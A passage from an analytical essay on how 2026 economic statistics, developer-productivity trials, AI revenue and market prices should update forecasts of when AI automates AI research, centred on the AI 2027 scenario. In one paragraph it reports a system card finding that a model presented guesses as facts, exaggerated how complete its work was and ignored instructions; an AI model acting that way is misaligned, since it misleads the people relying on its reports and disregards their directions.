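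A boom would have been much more informative. Its probability is 0.15 in the research-first case and 0.05 with long timelines, so seeing one would have tripled the odds of research-first short timelines against long ones, from about 0.3 to 1 to about 0.9 to 1. The probability of short timelines as a whole would have risen to 0.81. Most of that 0.81 would have been the broad-automation case, so the research-first case would have become slightly less likely overall, even though it became more likely relative to long timelines.

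The two possible updates, weighted by their probabilities, have to balance. A boom had a 17 percent chance and would have raised the probability of short timelines by 46 percentage points. Small effects had an 83 percent chance and lower it by 9 points. Both products come to about 7.6 points. So anyone who would have become more confident in short timelines after a boom has to become at least slightly less confident without one.

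### What economists expect from very capable AI

Someone who thinks capable AI would transform the economy within a year or two may find 0.85 too high. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey by the Chicago Fed, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities, suggests that most economists would not. It asked for growth forecasts under three descriptions of what AI can do by 2030, whether or not anyone has adopted it. In the "rapid" one, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance software engineer and paralegal, and robots can help in any home or factory.

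For 2025 to 2029, the median economist forecast average growth of 2.0 percent a year with slow AI progress, 2.6 percent with moderate progress and 3.3 percent with rapid progress. AI experts and highly accurate forecasters both forecast 3.7 percent with rapid progress. For the late 2040s, more than fifteen years after AI reached the capabilities in the rapid-progress case, the median forecasts ranged from 3.5 percent for economists to 5.3 percent for AI experts. The study summarizes growth in this case as around 4 percent.

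The economists' most common explanation, which Narayanan and Kapoor also give, was that general-purpose technologies take decades to raise productivity. The economists also mentioned shortages of power and chips, an aging population, trade wars, and people leaving the workforce. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs before 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

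The economists' published distributions can be used to calculate a likelihood ratio. Their combined forecasts center on 3.4 percent growth for rapid progress, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points, and on about 2.35 percent for slow and moderate progress together, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. If both distributions are roughly bell-shaped, five years of growth at 2.2 percent, the pace of the year to September 2026, would be 0.58 times as probable with rapid progress as without it. The economists on average gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance, and five such years should lower that only to about 9 percent. One or two years should lower it less, because growth in a single year varies more than a five-year average.

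Five years at 5 percent would have a ratio of about 3.3 and would raise the 14 percent to 35 percent. The survey did not ask whether AI would automate research or ordinary work first, so these ratios come from a different question. But they are lopsided in the same way as the worked example, in which a boom is strong evidence and a quiet economy is weak evidence.

### How much weight the survey can bear

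The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents about eight hours on average. The researchers paid the experts $100 an hour. They contacted 4,866 economists and AI specialists, and 147 finished, about 3 percent. After background checks, the sample contained 69 economists and 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy. Another 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public took part. The economists were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted their answers to correct for experience and region.

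The survey website displayed historical growth rates prominently, which may have pulled the forecasts toward the past. People who expect a lot from AI also seem to forecast less growth when asked about growth directly than their expectations of AI imply. Members of the public in the Chicago Fed study expected growth of 2.4 percent through 2029. A later survey by the Anthropic Institute asked 10,980 American adults how capable AI would be by 2030, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. When economists fed each person's answers into a growth model, the median result was growth of 5.3 percent in the year to 2030, and an average of about 3.4 percent a year from 2024. More than five months separated the surveys, so opinions may also have changed.

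Researchers in the Chicago Fed study also broke down the variation in economists' forecasts for growth by 2030. About 79 percent came from each economist's own uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI progress. Disagreement between economists about growth at the same level of progress accounted for 16.1 percent, and disagreement about how fast AI will progress for only 0.3 percent. Almost all the rest was each economist's own uncertainty about the pace of AI progress. Tom Cunningham had concluded in 2025 that people disagree about the AI and largely agree about the economics, but the disagreement among these economists was almost entirely about the economics.

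The gap between 16.1 and 0.3 is probably too wide. The researchers had to combine the slow and moderate descriptions, so two economists who disagreed about which of those was coming would count as disagreeing about economic effects. Two people could also imagine different abilities from the same description. Depending on the question, the researchers dropped between 11 and 21 percent of the economists' answers from this part of the analysis because those answers implied impossible probabilities. Still, the result fits a separate panel in February 2026, whose members thought rapid progress was more likely but gave much the same economic forecasts.

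If the finding is even roughly right, experts disagree most about the second row of the worked example, the probability of small effects in each case. A forecaster therefore has no consensus estimates to use for that row.

### From a quiet 2026 to 15 percent growth

The 0.30 for broad automation is the least certain number in the example. Small economic effects four years before 2030 should surprise anyone who expects broad automation by then, but how much depends on how gradually they expect the effects to grow.

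Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) calculate three such paths in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper in September. In their model, AI's effect depends mainly on the share of work that AI can help with, the share of that work for which people use it, and how much it raises productivity when they do.

In all three scenarios, the first is 14 percent in mid-2026, based on data on how people use Anthropic's model Claude, and the second is 10 percent, based on a Census Bureau survey of firms. Multiplying them gives the share of the economy's work done with AI, 1.4 percent. By 2030, that share is 4 percent in the "modest" scenario, 12 percent in the "substantial" one and 30 percent in the "extreme" one, and the economy grows by 2.4, 5.4 and 15.4 percent a year, respectively. In the extreme scenario, almost one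 in five people from office and professional jobs is unemployed.

The paper's formulas also give the path year by year. The table shows roughly how many percentage points AI adds to total factor productivity growth.

| Twelve months to | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Mid-2027 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Mid-2028 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.6 |

AI raises GDP more than it raises total factor productivity, because higher productivity attracts investment. In the extreme scenario, productivity in 2030 is 13 percent higher than it would have been without AI, and GDP is 32 percent higher. But in the year to mid-2026, productivity growth differs by only about a quarter of a percentage point between the extreme and modest paths, and ordinary revisions to the statistics are that large. Korinek and colleagues write that the paths diverge almost entirely after 2027,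 and that the data so far fit either a modest future or the very beginning of an extreme one.

This result is partly built in, because Korinek and colleagues made all three paths pass through the mid-2026 measurements, so the paths could not have differed at that date. They also attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Their paper therefore shows that small effects in 2026 are compatible with later growth of 15 percent, but not how likely such small effects would be on the way to that growth. The extreme scenario reaches it without a sudden jump, since its use of AI follows the S-shaped curve that economists often use for new technologies.

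We can learn little from the model about the research-first view. The economists chose AI's gains as an input, so progress in research can't improve AI in the model. In the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030. Nearly all the growth comes from AI doing office work, as in a broad-automation story.

In the simple arithmetic behind Christiano's forecast, the effects in the early years also depend heavily on the date of the first one-year doubling of world output. Moving that date from 2030 to 2032 makes a visible effect in 2026 too small to notice. So 0.30 suits someone who expected the economy itself to be transformed by 2030. Someone who expected strong AGI around 2030 and the full economic effect a couple of years later should use a higher number, perhaps 0.60.

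### Changing the inputs

The next table changes one part of the worked example at a time. In every row, short timelines start at 0.35.

| Change | Short timelines after small effects |
|---|---|
| None | 0.26 |
| All of the 0.35 on research first | 0.33 |
| All of the 0.35 on broad automation first | 0.15 |
| Probability of small effects with broad automation first: 0.60 | 0.30 |
| The same: 0.10 | 0.23 |
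| Probability of small effects with research first: 0.70 | 0.23 |
| The same: 0.95 | 0.28 |

The probability of short timelines falls in every row, but never to a negligible level. The size of the drop depends mostly on how a person divided the 0.35 before seeing the data. Two people who both start at 0.35 can end up at 0.33 and 0.15 after reading the same productivity release. Most of the disagreement over the statistics is therefore about which work AI will automate first, and the 2026 statistics do little to settle that for someone who gave the broad-automation view a low probability from the start.

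People have to update from the division of probability they actually started with. Suppose someone expected broad automation in 2024, saw a quiet economy, switched to the research-first view and left their overall forecast at 0.35. They would be moving the probability that broad automation lost to the research-first view, as if the failed prediction didn't count against their forecast. In the worked example, the research-first share of short timelines rises from 57 percent to 79 percent only because the probability of broad automation shrinks.

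Uncertainty about the statistics also weakens the update a little. Suppose one boom in ten would go unnoticed because something else, such as high energy prices, was holding the economy back. The probability of seeing small effects then rises from 0.30 to 0.37 if broad automation comes first, and by at most 0.015 in the other two cases. The updated probability of short timelines is then 0.27 instead of 0.26.

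### Why four quiet quarters are not four tests

In the worked example, small effects are 0.65 times as probable with short timelines as with long ones. Applying that ratio again for each quarter would be a mistake. After four quarters, the combined ratio would be 0.65 to the fourth power, or 0.18, and the probability of short timelines would fall from 35 to 9 percent.

Multiplying ratios is valid only if each new observation would be as surprising as the first. But companies that had not reorganized around AI by September were unlikely to have done so by December, whichever view is right. Suppose that with broad automation first, the probability of small effects was 0.33 through September and 0.30 through December. If effects were small through September, the probability that they stayed small through December is 0.30 divided by 0.33, or about 0.91. With long timelines, it is close to 1.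 The last quarter therefore adds a ratio of about 0.91, which the 0.30 in the example already includes.

Official statistics also overlap. Successive quarterly figures for year-over-year growth share three of their four quarters, and a revision to software prices or exports can change several quarters at once. A monthly jobs report, a productivity release and a GDP release may all reflect the same drop in demand.

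Waiting does add evidence when the views predict different things for the later period. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI adds 0.3 percentage points to productivity growth in the year to mid-2026 and 2.6 in the year to mid-2028. Little measured effect in the year to mid-2028 would therefore count heavily against that scenario, while the same result two years earlier would barely count.

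### Small effects after AI automates research

The research-first view gives a reason to expect little economic change only until AI automates AI research. If AI companies automated that research by the end of 2028, but AI was still adding less than a percentage point a year to economic growth at the end of 2031, few people would still defend the broad-automation view, since research would have been automated first. People would still disagree about whether automated research soon leads to strong AGI and a boom, or whether obstacles outside the laboratory keep change slow, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

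When AI took over research, a forecaster might have given a fast transformation a probability of 0.70 and the alternative 0.30. Assume, again for illustration, that three more years of small effects have a probability of 0.10 in the first case and 0.90 in the second. After those three years, the probability of a fast transformation falls from 0.70 to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27), or 0.21. The likelihood ratio is 0.11, compared with 0.89 for a quiet 2026.

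The 0.10 reflects the timing in *AI 2027*, where very fast growth follows the superhuman coder within two years. *AI 2027* also describes a takeoff five times slower as plausible, and in that case the boom might not have started by the end of 2031. A forecaster who takes that possibility seriously might use 0.30 instead. The probability of a fast transformation then falls from 0.70 to 0.44, which is still a much larger drop than the 2026 figures justify for someone with the research-first view.

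For this calculation, forecasters need to know when AI took over AI research, and they can't learn that from GDP. If companies had automated the research only in mid-2031, small economic effects at the end of that year would provide almost no evidence.

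## Which other signals do the forecasters accept as tests, and how have they turned out?

GDP can't show when AI takes over AI research, so early in 2026 the *AI 2027* forecasters listed other measurements they planned to follow: how much AI speeds up work at AI companies, how long a task AI can complete, what the leading companies earn and are worth, and scores on hard benchmarks. *AI 2027* gives numbers for most of these, so anyone can compare them with what happened.

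### Grading AI 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland published their first grades in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). A grade is the actual pace of change divided by the pace in the scenario. If a quantity doubles in six months in the scenario but takes a year in reality, the grade is 50 percent. The overall grade for 2025 was about 65 percent. In the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's.

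The result depends on how the predictions are averaged. The 15 grades for 2025 have an average of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. Kokotajlo and Lifland preferred to average within each category first, which gave 58 to 66 percent. This lowers the result because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule, and averaging by category gives those seven less weight. Their choice is reasonable, because they are mainly unsure what AI will be able to do with a given amount of computing power, and a data center that opens on time is little evidence about that.

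The list of predictions also changed. The summer update dropped the predictions for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which included one of the worst misses, and for late-2025 computing power, so part of the rise from 65 percent may come from the new list rather than from faster progress. Such differences affect the forecast dates. Kokotajlo calculates that the automated coder arrives in mid-2027 if progress runs at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, but in early 2028 at 60 percent.

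| In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI solves 85% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by mid-2025 (up from 72%) | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue reaches $18 billion at the end of 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |
| Best Chinese models are about six months behind | About seven months |
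| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| Leading company can keep out organized criminals and disgruntled staff by mid-2026 | Probably not |

The largest error was about public attention to AI, which barely changed in the survey Kokotajlo and Lifland had chosen to measure it. They suspect the survey was a bad measure. Public attention has little effect on how fast AI improves, so it probably shouldn't count toward a forecast of dates.

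The narrow lead matters more for the economy, because a company whose rivals are at most two months behind can't withhold its best models for as long as OpenBrain does. Economic effects should therefore arrive somewhat earlier than in the scenario.

The research multiplier got a grade of only 17 percent. Kokotajlo and Lifland explained why in spring 2026, in the comments of the AI newsletter Second Thoughts, whose author had cited the figure against them. When they wrote the scenario, they overestimated how much AI was already helping with AI research in early 2025. They later lowered that estimate but still graded progress from the original one. Suppose they had assumed the multiplier would rise from 1.3 in the spring to 1.6 by the end of the year, and now think it rose from 1.1 to 1.35. Measured from the original starting point, it rose by 0.05 instead of 0.3, which is 17 percent of the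 predicted pace. Measured from the corrected one, it rose by 0.25, or 83 percent.

These numbers are illustrative, but Kokotajlo and Lifland think the multiplier rose about as steeply as they had predicted, from a lower starting level. At the end of 2025 it was roughly at the level they had thought it had already reached in early 2025. Their forecast was wrong by perhaps eight months, but progress wasn't six times slower than they had predicted.

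### Do programmers work faster with AI?

Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered their estimate because of a trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, which is a coding uplift of about 0.84, where 1 means no effect. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

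METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial needed 18 percent less time with AI, an uplift of 1.22. The 47 new developers needed 4 percent less, an uplift of 1.04. The margins of error in both groups include a small slowdown.

METR thinks both numbers are probably too low, because by then many developers refused to work without AI. Some declined to join, though METR's cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 may also have been a reason. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it.

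If developers hold back even a few tasks, the trial can miss most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. With AI, eight of them take nine hours each and two take one hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 74, a 26 percent saving. If the developer submits only the eight, the measured saving is 10 percent. METR also found it hard to time people who do something else while an agent works, or who run several agents at once. METR considers the trial very weak evidence of how large the gain was.

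Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people judging their own productivity, which the developers in the first trial got wrong by about 40 percentage points. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording. Both can be true if, for example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in ten minutes instead of a day, but nobody would have spent a day on it without AI.

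The answers about value may still be too high. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people put their gain at tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

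Anthropic's staff report even larger productivity gains, averaging about fourfold according to the company's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document that describes the model's abilities and risks. According to METR, the figure came from a poll of 130 people on the company's chat system. In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier staff survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and considered it little evidence about the risk from automated research.

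It's also unclear what "fourfold" means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes several meanings. One is that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, including work that nobody would have attempted by hand. Another is that employees would have to do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking, to make up for losing AI. The essay's best guess for the second multiplier is only about 1.55, with 1.75 for engineering alone.

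Even a true fourfold gain in that second sense would not make AI progress four times as fast, because experiments still need computing power. Redwood Research estimates that the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to the speed of labor raised to the power 0.55, so labor that is four times as fast would improve algorithms 2.15 times as fast. In this estimate, better algorithms account for about two thirds of AI progress and more computing power for the rest, so AI as a whole would improve about 1.75 times as fast. If labor were only 1.55 times as fast, AI would improve about 1.2 times as fast.

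### From coding uplift to a date

The AI Futures Project now relies on coding uplift more than on any other signal to predict when the automated coder will arrive. Its simplest model assumes that the gain over working without AI, which is the uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median guesses are that the uplift was 2 in the summer of 2026, that the gain doubles every five months, and that the automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20.

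The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so it would reach 19 around the spring of 2028. At five-month intervals the uplift would be 2, 3, 5, 9 and 17, so the model will already have failed if the uplift is still close to 2 in early 2027.

| Change to Kokotajlo's guesses | Months until the automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Uplift now 4 (Anthropic's staff) | 13 |
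| Uplift now 1.2 (returning developers in METR's second trial) | 33 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
| Gain doubles every 10 months | 42 |
| Automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 |

A mistake about the current uplift would shift the forecast by about a year in either direction, but a mistake about the doubling time could shift it much more. The evidence for the doubling time is poor. It comes mostly from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which the uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, which would mean doubling every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was unusually good for its date, and then to five, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

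He points out that employees would not distort the doubling time if they exaggerated by the same proportion in both surveys. If they reported twice the true gain each time, the true gain still grew twelvefold. But the surveys differed, since the first figure is a median among 30 of the company's heaviest users of its coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from a broader poll.

METR's survey is more consistent, because the same people answered the same question about three dates. They estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027. The gain from AI therefore rose from 0.3 to 1 over the first year, doubling about every seven months. They expected it to reach only 1.5 over the second year, which implies a doubling time of about 20 months. With a five-month doubling time, the answer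 for March 2027 would be 6.3. People may be bad at such predictions, and these workers were mostly outside the leading AI companies, but they clearly didn't expect the growth that the model assumes.

The AI Futures Project previously relied mainly on coding time horizons, which measure the longest tasks AI can usually complete. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to do it. One model of the scenario's pace has AI completing three-week tasks with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, while a newer model of the same pace has it completing tasks about a year long. At the end of 2025, progress was at 104 percent of the first model's pace, but only 66 percent of the pace on an erroneous graph the team originally published. The team now gives this method less weight because nobody knows what time horizon the automated coder would need, or whether any finite one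 would be enough.

### How far has AI automated AI research?

*AI 2027* puts the research multiplier at 1.9 by the end of 2026. The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's data, interviewed about fifteen employees, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

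Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, as Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes.

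If AI caused 80 percent of a 1.9-fold acceleration, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. *AI 2027* attributes only half of progress to algorithms, so that speedup implies a research multiplier of about 2.4. The same calculation for the lower estimate, a 1.4-fold acceleration, gives a multiplier of about 1.6. The scenario's predicted multiplier of 1.9 lies between the two. By this measure, the research multiplier was close to schedule in late 2026, despite its 17 percent grade for 2025.

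Redwood Research's formula also provides a rough check on the staff surveys. For AI to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast, employees would have to work nearly four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff said. An overall speedup of 1.3 times, which follows from METR's lower figure, would require them to work about twice as fast, which is Kokotajlo's estimate for coding. Finding out which overall speedup is right would therefore shift the forecast by most of a year.

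Outsiders can't easily check any of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said publicly in August that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. Its private estimate was just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Most benchmark tasks also have clear answers, and AI companies can train for those more easily than for judgment.

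AI is speeding up research but is still far from automating it. In September, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. The model often presented guesses as facts, exaggerated how much of its work was complete, ignored instructions and repeated actions that were not working. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the next version, Mythos 5.2, could fully automate AI research. But the models are getting closer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold in July.

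So at the end of 2026, AI was speeding up AI research considerably but had not taken it over. The small economic effects of 2026 therefore came before the stage at which forecasters who hold the research-first view expect large ones.

### Can revenue count when productivity doesn't?

The scenario's clearest success is its revenue forecast. OpenBrain's revenue is $35 billion in 2026, and its annualized revenue (its latest revenue scaled up to a full year) reaches $55 billion by the end of the year. According to Anthropic's securities filing of November 2, the company's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion annualized, twelve times as much as a year earlier.

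The growth rates in the filing imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so Anthropic had taken in about $33 billion by the end of September. If fourth-quarter revenue matches the third quarter's, the year's total will be about $50 billion. The leading company is therefore well ahead of the scenario, though its quarterly growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third.

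Figures for the whole industry need more care, because combined revenue growth can speed up even if no single company's growth does. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose one company has revenue of $90 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another has revenue of $10 and grows tenfold. Their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up a larger share each year.

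The AI Futures Project also uses revenue to forecast when an automated coder will be built. It fits a curve that relates the leading company's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which has been rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters then guess how much revenue the company will have when it builds an automated coder, and use the curve to find the date. They assume revenue will grow five- to sevenfold a year rather than tenfold, because they expect growth to slow.

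Suppose the guess is $1 trillion a year, about 15 times Anthropic's rate in the third quarter. Anthropic would reach that in 14 months if it grew tenfold a year, and in 18 months if it grew sixfold. It would take 21 months at 47 percent a quarter, which is 4.7-fold a year and slightly below the forecasters' range. The automated coder would then arrive between late 2027 and the spring of 2028.

Kokotajlo finds it encouraging that revenue, coding uplift and time horizons all lead to similar dates. The agreement is some evidence for those dates, but the three methods are not independent. The same few people chose the parameters for all three and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored values that fit their existing views. Two of the methods also extrapolate the same trend in AI capabilities.

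Critics can fairly ask why strong revenue should count in favor of short timelines if weak productivity doesn't count against them. Kokotajlo and Lifland can answer that they predicted revenue in advance and could have been wrong. If OpenBrain's real counterparts had brought in only $10 billion of revenue in 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland would have had to lower their forecast. Companies also record revenue in the quarter they make a sale, while productivity rises only after customers have changed how they work. And $68 billion is only about 0.2 percent of US GDP, so revenue can grow twelvefold from a small base and be obvious in a company's accounts while the benefits to its customers are still too small to detect in national statistics.

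The best reply starts from the forecasters' own reason for watching revenue, which is that it indicates how much real-world value AI provides. If customers get that value, it should eventually appear in economic output. If it doesn't, customers may be paying to experiment, or because their investors expect them to use AI, and the revenue is weaker evidence of AI's ability than it looks. Second Thoughts makes the related point that the roughly $60 billion a year OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning in the spring of 2026 was enormous for such a young technology, but small for AI as capable as the benchmarks implied.

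Revenue also does little to support the research-first view in particular. Erdil, who expects broad automation first, extrapolates AI revenue too, and high sales to ordinary businesses are what we would expect if he is right. A forecaster who updates on revenue should therefore raise the probability of short timelines as a whole, with much of the increase going to scenarios in which AI transforms ordinary work before research.

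I would be inconsistent to ignore productivity while relying on revenue forever, and the method itself shows when the excuse runs out.

If the leading company earns $1 trillion a year when it builds the automated coder, half of its sales are American, and each dollar spent produces three dollars of extra output, its AI adds $1.5 trillion to the US economy, or about 5 percent of GDP. Nearly all of that would arrive within two years, at more than two percentage points a year. So a forecaster who expects the automated coder at that level of revenue should also expect a visible rise in productivity before the coder arrives, unless customers get little more than they pay for. Disregarding productivity was reasonable in 2026, but by the end of 2027 it would conflict with the revenue forecast.

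### Interest rates and share prices

Investors can act on their expectations before output rises. In 2023, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that if markets expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation) would be high. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. People who expect AI to kill them have even less reason to save. Either belief should push rates up, whether AI automates research or ordinary work first.

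Suppose an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much, and that people value the future 1 percent less for each year of waiting. If they expect their spending to grow 2 percent a year, they will lend for ten years at a real rate of about 3 percent. If they are certain AI will make them eight times as rich by then, they will demand about 24 percent. If they see a 20 percent chance of this and otherwise expect 2 percent growth, they will demand about 5 percent.

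A one-in-five chance of an enormous boom thus raises the rate by only two percentage points. A larger boom would hardly raise it further, because the other 80 percent of the time the lender still wants the money. Interest rates are therefore a good test of whether investors are confident in a boom, but not of whether they think one is merely possible.

Ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid a real rate of roughly 2 percent for most of 2023 to 2025. The rate would probably have been higher if many investors had expected explosive growth within ten years. Interest rates rose in 2026, but expensive energy can raise ordinary interest rates by raising expected inflation, without changing real rates. Companies that borrow heavily to build data centers also push up real rates, even if their lenders don't expect unusual growth.

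Low rates might also be compatible with investors expecting a boom. If workers expect to lose their wages while AI enriches the owners of capital, they have a reason to save more, which lowers rates. Some people may want to own as much as possible before AI arrives because they expect wealth to matter more afterward. Investors may also be wrong. Someone with short timelines can argue that investors have overlooked AI, as they have overlooked other things, and that few people can borrow enough to correct the mistake. But anyone who dismisses market prices for this reason can't cite them as evidence for short timelines when they rise.

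*AI 2027* predicts that the stock market will rise 30 percent during 2026. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, ended 2025 at about 6,850, so it would have to end 2026 at about 8,900. Between 1995 and 2025, it rose that much in only two calendar years, 1995 and 1997, so the prediction is bold. Even if the prediction came true, it would be only modest evidence about AI, because neither of those years led to an economic transformation.

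The scenario's predictions about AI company valuations are more specific. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $1 trillion in April 2026 and at least $2.5 trillion by the end of the year. In spring 2026, OpenAI's official valuation was $852 billion, Anthropic was reportedly raising money at $900 billion, and Lifland judged that valuations had roughly caught up with the scenario after lagging badly in 2025. An investor who pays a $2.5 trillion valuation for a company with $68 billion in annual revenue expects its profits to grow enormously, but those profits could come from decades of selling AI to ordinary businesses, even if AI never takes over its own development.

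## Are these forecasts protected from refutation?

A critic could accept all of these measurements and still object that none of them could have refuted the forecast. The research-first view expects little economic change until AI takes over AI research. A company may reach that stage in secret, only months before superintelligence, and if the expected year passes without visible change, the forecasters can pick a later one. Flat productivity then never counts against them, and governments have to decide what to do about AI before anyone can tell whether the forecast was right.

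Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a similar charge against a different theory, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AIs trained by anything like today's methods will develop alien goals and kill everyone. They ask for testable predictions about earlier systems, not an unfriendly superintelligence as proof, and call a theory that makes no such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes a related complaint about probabilities of AI doom, since there are no records of the end of the world like the parish records John Graunt used in 1662. Graunt, a London merchant, worked out from them that about 36 of every 100 children died before they turned six, and anyone could redo the sums.

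Both essays are about predictions that AI will kill everyone, rather than predictions of when AI will reach a given capability. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to check the forecast, but a forecast that AI companies will stop needing human engineers by the end of 2030 can be publicly shown to be wrong. The deadline makes this possible, since no number of years without automated AI research could refute a forecast that it will happen "someday".

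The complaint about timing is also partly mistaken. Time to test the forecast runs out only if the forecast is true, because if it is false, no takeoff comes and everyone has years to find out. But governments and companies still have to choose policies while the evidence is weak, and acting on a false forecast can be expensive.

### What the forecast forbids

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory has to rule out some possible observations. One of his favorite examples was Einstein's prediction that the sun's gravity bends starlight by a specific amount. Astronomers measured the bending during a 1919 eclipse, and a clearly different result would have counted against the theory.

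No outcome strictly contradicts a forecast expressed as a probability, because anyone who gave an event a 60 percent chance can blame bad luck if it doesn't happen. Popper argued that scientists have to decide beforehand how improbable a result must be under a forecast for them to count it as a refutation.

By that rule, the dates can't be refuted for a long time. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Brendan Halstead gives the automated coder a 60 percent chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035. The model's figures were 70 and nearly 90 percent, which Halstead thought too confident. If there is no automated coder in January 2030, an outcome with a 40 percent chance has occurred, which doesn't refute the forecast. If there is still none in January 2035, that outcome had a 20 percent chance, well above the 5 percent threshold that many scientists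 use to reject a hypothesis.

The forecasters published their expectation of small economic effects before the data came in. Kokotajlo's 2021 story included it, and *Introducing AI 2027* predicted only gradually improving agents in 2025 and 2026. They also published the order of events in advance. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is already concentrating in late 2025 on AI that can speed up AI research.

The scenario gives figures for revenue, valuations and computing power, and it could also have predicted that AI would add less than one percentage point to economic growth in 2026. Without such a figure, a forecaster can dispute what the prediction was if it turns out badly.

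The AI Futures Project describes the scenario's predictions as "concrete, falsifiable", and several have failed, including those on benchmark scores and public attention. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the team had seen no good scenarios that followed events all the way through. A scenario with monthly detail gives critics more to check than a single date, but most of what they can check early is about AI companies rather than the economy.

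### Would the tests have caught a false forecast?

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that passing a test supports a claim only if the test would probably have exposed the error had the claim been false. It is not enough that the claim could have failed. A smoke alarm without a battery stays silent even when the house is burning, so its silence is not evidence that there is no fire.

Small economic effects in 2026 fail Mayo's standard as evidence for the research-first view, because people who expect AI to take decades also predicted them. The successful revenue forecast does better by that standard, because revenue would probably have fallen short if AI had stopped improving in 2025. But the success is only weak evidence about whether AI will automate research or office work first.

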